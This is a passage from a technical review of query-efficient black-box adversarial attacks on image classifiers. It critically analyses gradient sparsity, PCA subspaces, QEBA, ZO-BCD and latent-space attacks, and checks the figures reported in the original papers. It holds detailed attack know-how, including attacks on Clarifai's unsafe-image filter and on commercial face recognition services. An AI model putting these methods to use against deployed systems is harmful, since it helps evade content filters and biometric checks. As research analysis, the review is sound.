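| Exponent $q$ | Size of the 1,000th entry | Share of squared length in the top 1,000 | Entries that stand out after 5,600 random probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 99.9% | about 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 57% | about 20 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 6% | none |
| 0 (all equal) | 1 | 0.4% | none |

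At $q=0.5$, a plot of the sorted entries on ordinary axes falls steeply, almost to zero within the first 1,000 places, but the remaining 267,000 entries still hold 43% of the squared length. At $q=0.25$ they hold 94%, although each is less than a fifth as large as the largest entry.

ZORO's compressibility assumption requires $q$ to be above 1 because the error bound for CoSaMP includes the summed magnitudes of all the entries CoSaMP leaves out, divided by $\sqrt s$. With $s=1{,}000$ and $q=1$, this term is about 14% of the gradient's length. With $q=0.5$, it is more than eight times that length, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

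The bound covers the worst case, though, and an attacker might do much better. The last column of the table gives a rough idea of how much. With 5,600 random probes (ZORO's number for $s=1{,}000$), each of CoSaMP's initial scores typically has a random error of about 1/75 of the gradient's length. The largest of 268,203 such errors is about 4.7 times that, so an entry has to exceed about 6% of the gradient's length to stand out. At $q=0.25$ even the largest entry is only 3% of the length, so the attacker finds nothing. At $q=0.5$ about 20 entries stand out, and they account for 27% of the squared length.

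Those 20 entries would be plenty for an attack. With the right values, they alone would give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.5, and NES needs about 89,000 random directions to do as well. Sparse recovery could therefore be very useful on gradients that fail ZORO's assumption but useless on slightly flatter ones. The difference depends on the exponent, which neither group fitted. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the entries are fairly similar in size, which suggests a low exponent, at least for the networks they tested.

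Cai and colleagues also plotted sorted second derivatives to support their assumption that the sum of the magnitudes, $H$, is small. The same problem is worse here because Inception v3 has 72 billion second derivatives. If their magnitudes fell as $1/i$, their sum would be 26 times the largest. If they fell as $1/\sqrt i$, it would be 536,000 times the largest, yet both curves would look steep.

### ZORO's attack on Inception v3

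The other evidence for sparsity is the success of attacks that assume it. Cai and colleagues used ZORO to attack 100 random ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly. ZORO minimized the attack loss plus a penalty on the number of changed values. To keep the computation manageable, it picked 2,000 random pixels at each step and used 50 queries to look for the 10 that mattered most. It could take 200 steps, or about 10,000 queries in total.

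They compared it with three methods that don't assume sparsity, each using 10 queries per step for up to 1,000 steps. ZO-SCD probes individual coordinates, ZO-SGD averages over random directions, and ZO-AdaMM adds momentum, which carries over part of the earlier steps. The table gives the Euclidean length of the change, with pixel values scaled to a range of 1. The query counts are the average number of steps to the first success multiplied by the queries per step.

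| Method | Success rate | Values changed | Length of the change | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZO-SCD | 78% | 0.89% | 57.5 | 2,400 |
| ZO-SGD | 78% | 100% | 37.9 | 1,590 |
| ZO-AdaMM | 81% | 100% | 28.2 | 1,720 |
| ZORO | 90% | 0.73% | 21.1 | 2,950 |

ZORO succeeded most often and made the smallest changes by both measures. It used 86% more queries on average than ZO-SGD, though Cai and colleagues describe its query count as slightly worse than the others'. The averages cover only successful attacks, and ZORO's extra successes are probably on harder images, which may explain part of the gap.

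The small number of changed values is weak evidence that the gradient is sparse. ZORO can change at most 10 values per step, so an average attack of 59 steps can change at most 590 of the 65,536 values, or 0.9%. ZO-SCD doesn't assume sparsity and still changed only 0.89%.

The changes are also large. If the 0.73% refers to the 65,536 values, ZORO changed about 480 of them, and a length of 21.1 means it moved them by nearly the full range on average. Cai and colleagues tried removing the changes with a median filter, a standard remedy for speckle noise. With a filter of size 3, the classifier again labelled 92% of the attacked images correctly, but it mislabelled 7% of the originals.

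An attack counted as a success if it changed the label within the query budget, however much it altered the image. Ilyas and colleagues describe 4.0 as a typical limit on the Euclidean length of the total change to an image, and ZORO's average is five times that. ZORO's 90% success rate therefore can't be compared with the NES success rates from the first section, where the attacker had to stay within a fixed limit.

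In the ZO-SCD row, 0.89% of the values reportedly change. If each moves by at most 1, the change can't be longer than 24, or 49 if the percentage refers to all 268,203 values of an Inception v3 image. The reported length is 57.5, so either one of the two figures is wrong or the attack left the valid range of pixel values. This makes ZO-SCD a poor baseline for judging ZORO's distortion.

Cai and colleagues report that gradients in their experiments were less compressible closer to the optimum, which is why AdaZORO can raise $s$. Measurements on clean images may therefore overstate how compressible gradients are in the later steps of an attack, although an attack stops as soon as the label changes, which may be well before the loss reaches its optimum. On ImageNet, they used plain ZORO with $s$ fixed at 10 because they considered the gradients compressible enough. If they had run AdaZORO instead,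 the $s$ it settled on would have been a direct estimate of how many gradient entries matter.

### Wavelets and random blocks

*A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization* (Cai, Lou and colleagues, 2021) develops the block idea into a separate method, ZO-BCD. It splits the inputs into random blocks once, then at each step picks one block at random and runs ZORO's sparse recovery on that block alone, which greatly reduces the computation. A variant uses shifted copies of a single random vector as probes to save memory.

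Cai, Lou and colleagues also tried changing an image's wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels, converting the result back into pixels before each query. Since wavelets pick out the important features of an image, the researchers expected the gradient to be even sparser with respect to the coefficients than with respect to the pixels.

Wavelets are known to compress images, but sparse recovery needs a compressible gradient. If the wavelet transform preserves lengths, the gradient with respect to the coefficients is the wavelet transform of the pixel gradient, so the question is whether the pixel gradient looks like a natural image. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that the gradients of ordinary classifiers look like noise, which wavelets can't compress. The log magnitude of these gradients has a correlation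 of −0.44 with the log strength of the edges in the image, so they tend to be larger in flat regions. This fits with the wavelet plot of Ilyas and colleagues, though they used a different wavelet from the same family.

With a budget of 10,000 queries, ZO-BCD fooled Inception v3 on 92% of 1,000 correctly classified images. Its changes had an average length of 14.1, and it used 2,131 queries on average. When it attacked only the coefficients larger than 0.05 in magnitude, it succeeded on 96% of the images, and the average length fell to 13.7 and the average number of queries to 1,662. The attacker can find these coefficients from the image without making any queries.

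The comparison with ZORO is less rigorous than it looks. Cai, Lou and colleagues appear to have reused old results for ZORO and the three other baselines, since the figures are identical to the earlier ones, which came from 100 images. With 100 images, a success rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so ZO-BCD's 92% is not clear evidence of an improvement. The reduction in distortion from 21.1 to 14.1 is more convincing.

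It's also unclear how much of the success comes from sparsity. Each block had 170 coefficients, and ZO-BCD used 52 queries to find the 10 most important. This assumes that about one coefficient in 17 matters, compared with one in 200 for ZORO. With 52 probes for 170 unknowns, ordinary least squares would capture 31% of the block's squared gradient length on average, whether or not the gradient was sparse. Measuring all the coefficients one by one would take 171 queries, only about three times as many. Running the attack on the same blocks with least squares in place of CoSaMP would show how much sparse recovery adds, but Cai, Lou and colleagues don't report this comparison.

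The query counts even suggest that influence is widely spread. At 52 queries per step, an average successful attack took 41 steps, so it looked at about 7,000 of the 676,353 wavelet coefficients, or 1%. (The paper calls 676,353 slightly larger than the pixel dimension, but it is 2.5 times larger, because the transform extends the image at its borders.) If a few hundred coefficients held nearly all of the gradient, a random 1% would contain only a few of them. The attack succeeded anyway, which is easier to explain if useful coefficients are almost everywhere. However, even a modest gradient can be enough when the size of the change is not limited.

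Cai, Lou and colleagues also varied the assumed sparsity level, keeping the number of blocks at 4,000:

| Assumed share of coefficients that matter | Success rate | Length of the change | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 86% | 22.6 | 2,440 |
| 2.5% | 93% | 16.5 | 2,086 |
| 5% | 91% | 14.0 | 2,109 |
| 10% | 90% | 13.1 | 2,364 |

They read this as a sign that the method is robust to the choice. But the distortion falls steadily as the sparsity assumption weakens, and the strictest assumption did worst on every measure. These results give no sign that 1% of the coefficients hold most of the gradient, though they aren't a clean test of sparsity, because a smaller $s$ also means fewer probes per step.

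ZO-BCD's theory doesn't settle the matter either. It requires the gradient to have at most $s$ non-zero entries, since it's unclear whether random blocks of a merely compressible gradient would be compressible too. It also relies on the non-zero entries being spread evenly over the blocks, with no block holding more than 1.1 times its fair share. The theorem guarantees this with a probability of at least

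$$1-2J\exp\!\left(-\frac{0.01\,s}{3J}\right)$$

where $J$ is the number of blocks. In the main image attack, $J$ was about 4,000 and $s/J$ about 8, which makes the expression a large negative number, so the guarantee is empty.

The clearest benefit of wavelets was lower distortion. Cai, Lou and colleagues also attacked a classifier of one-second voice commands. Changing the sound wave directly took 894 queries on average, but the added noise was louder than the command. Changing wavelet coefficients took 3,452 queries, but the noise was about 14 decibels quieter than the command. Both versions succeeded on nearly every clip.

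### Transformers and adversarially trained networks

Both sides of the dispute took their measurements from an ordinary Inception v3. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images alongside or instead of clean ones, changes the gradient substantially.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two convolutional networks, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet. They counted the gradient entries below several fixed thresholds and found more of them after training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. This alone doesn't show that the gradient is more concentrated, since shrinking every entry by the same factor also pushes more of them below a threshold. They therefore also computed the Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on the gradient's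 overall size:

$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|}{\sqrt d-1}$$

Here $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the magnitudes of the entries of $g$. The measure is 0 if all entries have the same magnitude and 1 if only one entry is non-zero. The measure rose with the size of the attacks used in training.

For comparison, the power laws in the first table have a Hoyer sparsity of 0.98 at $q=1$, 0.45 at $q=0.5$ and 0.06 at $q=0.25$. SCOBO's limit on the summed magnitudes, $\sqrt s\,\|g\|$, requires a Hoyer sparsity of at least 0.94 for $s=1{,}000$ on an image of Inception v3's size. An increase in sparsity after adversarial training therefore helps an attacker only if it brings the sparsity close to that level.

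Lunk and colleagues also explain why the increase happens. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can raise the loss by about $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, so training against such attacks implicitly penalises $\|g\|_1$, much as LASSO penalises the $\ell_1$ norm of a model's coefficients. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks penalises the gradient's Euclidean length. In their experiments, neither this nor weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, raised the Hoyer sparsity. Their proof covers a variant of adversarial training for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite data, growing width and vanishing attack size, so the evidence for deep networks is experimental.

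There is less evidence on vision transformers. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared two Swin transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, on ImageNet. One was adversarially trained, and the other was trained to have small gradients on clean images. The adversarially trained model had sparser gradients, almost entirely because of the green colour channel. But the extra sparsity consists of entries with magnitudes between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-9}$, while the average entry in such models is around $10^{-4}$. Entries below $10^{-9}$ contribute essentially nothing to the squared length of the gradient in either model, so the difference would hardly affect a sparse recovery method. The comparison also leaves out ordinary transformers, so we can't use it to tell whether transformer gradients are more or less concentrated than those of Inception v3.

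Adversarial training makes sparse recovery harder in another way, because it shrinks the whole gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give these average sums of gradient magnitudes on 10,000 validation images:

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 57 |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37 |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 34 |

When the gradient is smaller, the finite differences that the attacker measures are smaller too, but rounding errors in the returned scores stay the same size. The noise term in ZORO's error bound is fixed, so for Swin-B it would be about 100 times larger relative to the gradient.

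A sparser gradient also doesn't mean that a network is much easier or harder to fool by changing a few pixels. *SparseFool* (2018), by Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, is a white-box attack that tries to change as few pixels as possible. To fool a network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it had to change 2.44% of the pixels, which they consider only slightly more than for the ordinary network.

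## What do principal components add, and where do they come from?

Sparse recovery looks for a few large gradient entries without knowing where they are. An attacker who already has a rough idea of where gradients lie can skip this search. Suppose that for most pictures a good part of the gradient lies in a subspace of dimension $n$ (the set of all combinations of $n$ chosen directions), with $n$ much smaller than $d$. The attacker can then use queries only to probe that subspace. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, finds such directions from a collection of examples. Attackers have applied it to natural images and to the gradients of networks they own.

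### What PCA computes

Take $K$ example vectors with $d$ entries each, subtract their average, and call the results $x_1,\dots,x_K$. The covariance matrix is

$$C=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}x_jx_j^{\top}.$$

The principal components are the eigenvectors of the examples' covariance matrix. They are at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalue of each one is the variance of the examples along it. PCA sorts them from largest variance to smallest. If an attacker approximates every example using only the first $n$ components, the average squared error is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, and no other set of $n$ directions gives a smaller error.

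Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. For a collection of two-pixel images, the first component is therefore close to $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which brightens both pixels, and the second is close to $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which brightens one and darkens the other. The gradient of a classifier's loss lies almost entirely along the first component if the loss depends on the sum of the two pixels, but is nearly perpendicular to it if the loss depends on their difference, as in an edge detector. The leading components of images therefore help an attacker only if the classifier is sensitive to the ways images vary most. PCA on gradients avoids that assumption but requires the attacker to have gradients.

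### When a subspace saves queries

Let the captured share be the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies inside the subspace. The attacker draws $B$ random probes $u_1,\dots,u_B$ in the subspace, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and measures $\langle g,u_i\rangle$ for each. The estimate is

$$\hat g=\sum_{i=1}^{B}\langle g,u_i\rangle\,u_i .$$

This is the part of $g$ that lies in the space spanned by the probes, so the squared cosine between $\hat g$ and $g$ is the fraction of $\|g\|^2$ that the probes pick up. The probes see only the part of $g$ inside the subspace. They span $B$ of its $n$ dimensions in a random orientation, so on average they pick up $B/n$ of that part's squared length. Hence

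$$\mathbb E\bigl[\cos^2(\hat g,g)\bigr]=\text{captured share}\times\frac Bn ,$$

compared with $B/d$ for probes drawn from the full space. A subspace therefore helps only if its captured share exceeds $n/d$. A subspace that someone picks at random captures $n/d$ on average and gains nothing.

For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d=150{,}528$. With $B=100$ probes in the full space, the cosine is about $\sqrt{100/150{,}528}=0.026$. In a subspace with $n=9{,}408$, a sixteenth of $d$, and a captured share of 0.25, the cosine rises to $\sqrt{0.25\times100/9{,}408}=0.052$. The captured share is four times the break-even value of one sixteenth, so 25 probes in this subspace give the same cosine as 100 in the full space.

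This requirement is much weaker than the one for sparse recovery. Ilyas and colleagues found no significant sparsity in a PCA basis, but capturing a modest share can be enough. Suppose that 1,000 components of an Inception v3 image hold 5% of its squared length. That is far too little for CoSaMP, but it is 13 times the break-even share, and measuring those components directly would give a cosine of 0.22.

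### Components of images, and random groups

Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-Box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, used the components of images. Their attacker computes the components $w_1,w_2,\dots$ from data that resemble the classifier's training set, then measures the derivative along each of the first $n$ with two queries and adds up the results:

$$\hat g=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+\delta w_i)-L(x-\delta w_i)}{2\delta}\,w_i .$$

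The attacker measures every direction in the subspace, so the estimate involves no randomness and the squared cosine equals the captured share. The attacker then takes one step of the fast gradient sign method, or many smaller steps with a new gradient estimate for each. The loss is the gap between the two highest logits, the numbers a network computes just before it turns them into probabilities. An attacker who sees only probabilities can recover the gap by taking logarithms.

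Their other method needs no data. The attacker splits the input values at random into groups of equal size, moves all the values in a group together, and assigns each of them the group's average derivative. Groups of 8 form a subspace of dimension $d/8$. If the gradient's entries have no common sign, most of the derivatives in a group cancel, so this subspace captures only about an eighth of the gradient's squared length. By the subspace rule, random groups are then no better than the same number of random directions.

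Random groups can still work well on small images. With groups of 8, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.35, whatever the image size. An MNIST digit has 784 input values, so this takes 98 groups and, at two queries per group, 196 queries. Using only 98 groups on an Inception v3 image would give a cosine of 0.02.

The table combines results from the 2017 paper and its later published version, *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*. The results use 100 components for MNIST and 400 for CIFAR-10, each about an eighth of $d$. Each entry gives the success rate and the queries per image.

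| Attack | Components of images | Random groups of 8 | Every derivative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, one step, any wrong label | 88% (200) | 62% (196) | 93% (1,568) |
| CIFAR-10, one step, any wrong label | 67% (800) | 67% (768) | 86% (6,144) |
| MNIST, 40 steps, chosen label | 96% (8,000) | 74% (about 8,000) | nearly 100% (62,720) |
| CIFAR-10, 10 steps, chosen label | 81% (about 8,000) | 97% (about 8,000) | 100% (61,440) |

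The limits on each input value were 0.3 of the full range for MNIST, which is very visible, and 8 of 255 brightness steps for CIFAR-10. (The 2017 paper gives 112 queries for groups of 7 on MNIST, but that is the number of groups. Each one takes two queries.)

PCA helped a lot on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it didn't help at all in a single step, and over 10 steps it did clearly worse than random groups. Bhagoji and colleagues describe PCA as the better method for single steps, but this is clear only on MNIST. MNIST digits all have the same size and position on a black background, so a few components describe most of the variation among them. CIFAR-10 photographs vary much more.

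The poor result over 10 steps probably has a different cause, the reuse of the same components at every step. All ten estimates lie in the same 400 dimensions, so the attacker never learns anything about the other 2,672. The grouping algorithm draws new groups for each estimate, so its errors differ from step to step and partly cancel.

PCA did better against the CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained on multi-step attacks. Over 10 steps, it succeeded on 51% of images, compared with 42% for random groups and 57% for a white-box attack. If adversarial training makes gradients look more like pictures and less like noise, the principal components of pictures should capture more of those gradients. However, this result comes from a single network with an accuracy of only 79%.

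### Components of gradients

PCA on gradients chooses the subspace to maximise the quantity that matters. Scale each gradient in a collection to length 1 and let $M$ be the average of $gg^\top$ over the collection. For directions $w_1,\dots,w_n$ of length 1 at right angles to each other, the average captured share is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i^{\top}Mw_i ,$$

and the top $n$ eigenvectors of $M$ make this as large as possible. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so the sum of the first $n$ is the average captured share itself, and the attacker can read it off without making a query. Without the rescaling, images with large gradients count for more.

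A black-box attacker can't get gradients from the target, so the gradients have to come from other networks. In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) took them from reference models, surrogate models whose gradients the attacker uses only to build the subspace. They expected the main components to be similar across networks, so the reference models wouldn't need the same training data as the target.

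QEBA is a decision-based attack that extends an earlier one, HopSkipJumpAttack. The attacker starts with a picture that already has the label they want, such as a fish, and gradually turns it into a picture of something else, such as a cat, while the classifier keeps answering "fish". Let $S$ be the score for "fish" minus the highest other score. The attacker never sees $S$, only whether it is positive. Each iteration has three steps:

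1. At an image on the boundary, where $S$ is zero, add small random probes $u_1,\dots,u_B$ from the subspace and query each result. If the label is still "fish", count the probe as $+1$, otherwise as $-1$. The average of the probes, weighted by these signs, estimates the gradient of $S$.
2. Move along the estimate, which takes the image deeper into the "fish" region.
3. Move in a straight line towards the cat picture, using a binary search to stop just before the label changes.

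The signs carry information only because the image is on the boundary. Further inside the "fish" region every small probe would return the same label.

Li and colleagues prove that the expected cosine of the estimate is at most

$$c_n\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac Bn},$$

where $\rho$ is the square root of the captured share, and that it approaches this value as the probes get smaller. This is the subspace rule with a factor $c_n$ for the loss of everything but the signs. For large $n$ the factor is about 0.8, so seeing only labels costs a fifth of the cosine, which the attacker can win back with 57% more probes. In the full space, with 100 probes, the formula gives 0.02, as the paper says. Li and colleagues report that a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions reached $\rho=0.5$, a captured share of 0.25, and that this raises the cosine to about 0.06. That can't be right, since the bound is 0.052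 even with $c_n=1$. With the correct factor the cosine is about 0.04.

The theorem also shows that reducing the dimension lets the attacker use larger probes. If the boundary curves, a probe can return the wrong sign, and a larger probe makes this more likely. Let $\ell$ be the largest rate at which the gradient of $S$ changes per unit of distance, and let $\delta$ be the size of the probe. The guaranteed cosine is positive only if $\ell\delta/(2\|\nabla S\|)$ is below roughly $1.2/\sqrt n$, so cutting the dimension by a factor of 16 allows probes four times as large. This helps with services that accept only whole brightness steps.

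When Li and colleagues used QEBA to attack face recognition services from MEGVII and Microsoft, rounding changed each probe before it reached the classifier. So they rounded the images themselves before uploading them and used the rounded probes in the average. The rounded probes no longer lie exactly in the subspace, but they match the images that produced the answers. The subspaces gave smaller changes than HopSkipJumpAttack for the same number of queries, though the paper shows only one pair of pictures per service.

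### A matrix too large for memory

For ImageNet, Li and colleagues averaged the gradients of five pretrained networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG16, WideResNet and GoogleNet) on each image. Averaging keeps what the gradients have in common and dampens what is peculiar to one network. They used 280,000 images, which they say came from the ImageNet validation set. That set has only 50,000 images, so either the number or the description is wrong.

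With 280,000 gradients of 150,528 entries each, the matrix $X$ holds 42 billion numbers, or about 170 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number. The covariance matrix would take another 90 gigabytes, and an exact eigenvector computation on a matrix of that size is very slow. Li and colleagues therefore stored each gradient as a separate row and used randomised PCA, an approximate method by Halko, Martinsson and Tropp. In outline, it works like this:

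1. Draw a random matrix $\Omega$ with $d$ rows and slightly more than $n$ columns.
2. Compute $Y=X^{\top}(X\Omega)$. This is a sum with one term $g_j(g_j^{\top}\Omega)$ for each gradient, so the computer can load one gradient, add its term and discard it. Directions in which the gradients vary a lot dominate the result.
3. Turn the columns of $Y$ into directions of length 1 at right angles to each other.
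4. Project the gradients onto these few thousand directions and run ordinary PCA on the much smaller result.

The attacker does this once and can then reuse the components for every image. The 9,408 components still take up 5.7 gigabytes, and making one random probe means combining all of them.

### Did gradient components beat simpler subspaces?

Li and colleagues compared PCA with two subspaces that need neither data nor models. For the first, they drew random values for a 56 by 56 image and enlarged it to 224 by 224 by bilinear interpolation, so that neighbouring pixels change together. For the second, they combined the lowest spatial frequencies, which describe slow changes across the picture. Both have $3\times56\times56=9{,}408$ dimensions, like the PCA subspace. They attacked a ResNet-18 on 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures. An attack succeeded if the mean squared error between the final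 image and the picture it should resemble fell below a threshold. A threshold of 0.001 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 12.3. A threshold of 0.0001 corresponds to 3.9, close to the limit of 4.0 that Ilyas and colleagues call typical.

| Distance, queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | Enlarged small image | Low frequencies | Gradient components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.3, 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
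| 12.3, 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 3.9, 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 3.9, 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

All three subspaces did far better than the full space. For the smaller distance, the two simpler ones achieved with 10,000 queries roughly what HopSkipJumpAttack achieved with 20,000. This saving is smaller than the fourfold one that a captured share of 0.25 would suggest, but the rule applies to the cosine of a single estimate, and an attack's progress needn't be proportional to that cosine.

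The gradient components were no better than the other two, and in the third row they did somewhat worse. With 50 pairs, the gap between 32% and 20% is six images, so it could be chance. But PCA should have had an advantage because, up to the details of centring and scaling, no subspace of the same size captures more of the reference gradients. If it brought no gain on the target, then either its advantage doesn't transfer from the reference models to ResNet-18, or gradients have little shared structure beyond the smoothness that the other two subspaces already capture. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 gradients were too few to find good components in 150,528 dimensions. Measuring how much of the target's own gradients each subspace captures would distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives only the single value of $\rho$.

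Another possible reason is that QEBA draws its 100 probes at random from all 9,408 components, although PCA sorts them by importance. On the reference gradients, the first 100 components hold on average at least a 94th of what all 9,408 hold, and probably much more. An attacker who measured those 100 first should get a better first estimate. But measuring the same directions at every step would stop providing new information, as happened with Bhagoji and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10. A sensible compromise would be to draw components at random but favour the early ones.

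### What the attacker needs, and what the subspace misses

Computing the principal components of images requires pictures similar to those the classifier learned from. Computing the components of gradients requires pictures, at least one trained network and a lot of computation. Random groups, enlarged images and low frequencies need none of these. Bhagoji and colleagues used random groups to attack Clarifai's filter for unsafe images, and fooled it on 20 of 21 pictures with about 200 queries per image.

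The ImageNet experiment is also a fairly easy test of transfer, because the reference models and the target were all trained to recognise ImageNet classes, and one reference model, ResNet-50, is a larger relative of the target. Li and colleagues also attacked a network that identifies 100 celebrities. The paper describes no components other than the ImageNet ones. If they were reused here, they did transfer to a different task, since 94% of attacks came within a distance of 12.3 after 5,000 queries. But 90% of HopSkipJumpAttack's attacks did too, so this target was too easy to show a clear difference between the methods.

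An attacker who probes only within the subspace learns nothing about what lies outside it, however many queries they make. With a captured share of 0.25, the cosine can never exceed 0.5. An attacker in the full space would need about 37,600 probes per estimate to reach that, so this limit rarely matters for a single estimate. It matters more for the size of the final change. If the boundary is flat and the whole change must lie in the subspace, the shortest successful change is $1/\rho$ times as long as the shortest one overall, or twice as long here. A subspace should therefore help most when queries are scarce, and an attacker with a large budget who wants the smallest possible change should eventually leave it.

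An attacker who has reference models can also use their gradients at the picture under attack directly. QEBA doesn't do this and uses the models only to learn about gradients in general. If a surrogate model's gradient at that picture has a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's, it is a better direction than 100 queries in the subspace provide, and it requires no queries.

### Subspaces that change with the picture

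*Consistency-Sensitivity Guided Ensemble Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in Low-Dimensional Spaces* (Yuan and He, 2021) uses surrogate gradients in this way. Its "low-dimensional space" consists of the weights of a mixture of three surrogate models, together with a division of the image into 16 by 16 blocks. The mixture's gradient is a weighted sum of the three models' gradients, so at any point in the attack the direction lies in a three-dimensional space. This space differs for each picture, unlike a fixed set of directions in pixel space.

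The attacker computes an adversarial change from the mixture, applies it only in a random 15% of the blocks, and queries the target with the result. The attacker then uses least squares to find the mixture weights that best reproduce all the target's scores so far, and trains each surrogate further on the scores to bring it closer to the target. A second training objective makes the surrogates agree with each other on extra attacked images, which takes no queries.

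On CIFAR-10, this fooled a ResNet on 90.9% of images and a DenseNet on 96.1%. For the rest, the attacker goes through the blocks one by one, reverses the sign of the change in each, and keeps the reversal if the target's score moves in the right direction. The order comes from a sensitivity map, which adds up the magnitudes of the surrogate gradients at each position over all earlier queries. This second stage raised the success rate to 100% on both networks. It took 113.3 queries on average when the attacker followed the map and 140.7 when the order was random, so the map saved about a fifth. The comparison is fair because only the order differed, but it also shows that random order works nearly as well.

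The comparison with other attacks on ImageNet is less reliable. Yuan and He say they allowed 1,500 queries per image, but their table lists an average of 2,182 for NES on one network, so the figures for the older methods must come from runs with larger budgets. Against Inception v3, their attack averaged 190 queries and failed on 1.8% of images. Square Attack, a random search that uses no surrogate, averaged 197 queries and failed on 0.3%.

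Another way to adapt the subspace is to learn a curved one. *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* extends QEBA's analysis to nonlinear maps from a small space to the space of images, and gives conditions under which these are better than linear ones. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder $E$ compresses an image to a short vector and a decoder $G$ reconstructs the image from it. Their attacker searches among the short vectors, which form the latent space. For a candidate vector $z$, the attacker queries the image

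$$x+G(z)-G(E(x)).$$

Reconstructions are slightly blurry, so querying $G(z)$ itself would damage the picture even without an attack. Adding the difference $G(z)-G(E(x))$ to $x$ instead avoids most of this damage, and the query is exactly $x$ when $z=E(x)$.

As in QEBA, the attacker finds a boundary point and estimates the boundary's orientation from the labels of random probes. This attack uses about 30 probes at the first step and more later. The attacker then searches along a semicircle in latent space that runs from the current boundary point back to $E(x)$. Every point on it is at least as close to $E(x)$ as the boundary point was, so the latent distance never grows, but the distance between the images may.

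Khine and colleagues argue that taking differences of two reconstructions doubles the number of dimensions available to the attacker, from $k$ to $2k$, where $k$ is the length of the latent vector. Their proof gives $2k$ as an upper limit for the set of differences between any two reconstructions. But in an attack on a given picture, the reconstruction $G(E(x))$ is fixed, so the possible changes are the decoder's outputs shifted by a constant. Shifting a set adds no dimensions, so the benefit of their formula is the sharper picture.

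The tests used 200 images per network. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the change to the ImageNet images. ViT is a vision transformer. CGBA, the pixel-space attack that introduced the semicircle search, was restricted to low frequencies in these tests.

| Target, goal, queries | Latent Geometric Chords | HopSkipJumpAttack | CGBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, any wrong label, 1,000 | 7.3 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
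| ResNet-50, any wrong label, 10,000 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| ResNet-50, chosen label, 10,000 | 12.8 | 21.6 | 77.9 |
| ViT, any wrong label, 1,000 | 11.0 | 28.6 | 13.2 |
| ViT, any wrong label, 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| ViT, chosen label, 10,000 | 6.3 | 10.7 | 13.7 |

Khine and colleagues say in their introduction that the attack makes targeted changes to ResNet-50 images six times smaller than the state of the art. That is true of the comparison with CGBA, which did very badly in this test, but HopSkipJumpAttack's changes were only 1.7 times as large. In the fifth row, the latent search is ahead at 1,000 queries and well behind at 10,000, as one would expect from a search in a subspace. On VGG16, another convolutional network, it was also behind HopSkipJumpAttack at 10,000 queries. Khine and colleagues accept the larger changes because their images score higher on measures of perceived similarity,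 though on ViT the structural similarity scores differ only slightly, 0.996 against 0.993.

Although trained on ImageNet pictures, the autoencoder also worked for attacks on networks trained to recognise places. With 10,000 queries to such a ResNet-50, the average change to an image was 2.4 for the latent search and 5.8 for HopSkipJumpAttack. The choice of autoencoder made a bigger difference. When Khine and colleagues replaced their VGG16-based autoencoder with one based on ResNet-50, the average change after 10,000 queries in targeted attacks on a ViT grew from 6.3 to 10.9, which is no better than HopSkipJumpAttack in the full pixel space.

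## Can the structure of images stand in for queries?

Random groups of pixels capture no more of the gradient than random directions do, but groups of neighbouring pixels capture more. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and have similar colours, so a classifier tends to respond to them similarly. An attacker who relies on this needs no training images or surrogate model.

### How much a tile saves

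Suppose the attacker divides each colour channel into square tiles of $b$ pixels and always moves the pixels of a tile together. The possible changes then form a subspace of dimension $d/b$. Averaging the gradient over each tile gives the part of it that lies in this subspace. If the gradient's entries average zero and have similar variances, and two entries in the same tile have an average correlation of $r$, the captured share is about

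$$\frac{1+(b-1)\,r}{b}.$$

By the subspace rule, the attacker then needs $1+(b-1)r$ times fewer probes. With tiles of 6 by 6 pixels and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 4.5. A gradient with such weak correlations would still look like noise, so tiles can help even though the gradients of ordinary classifiers look noisy.

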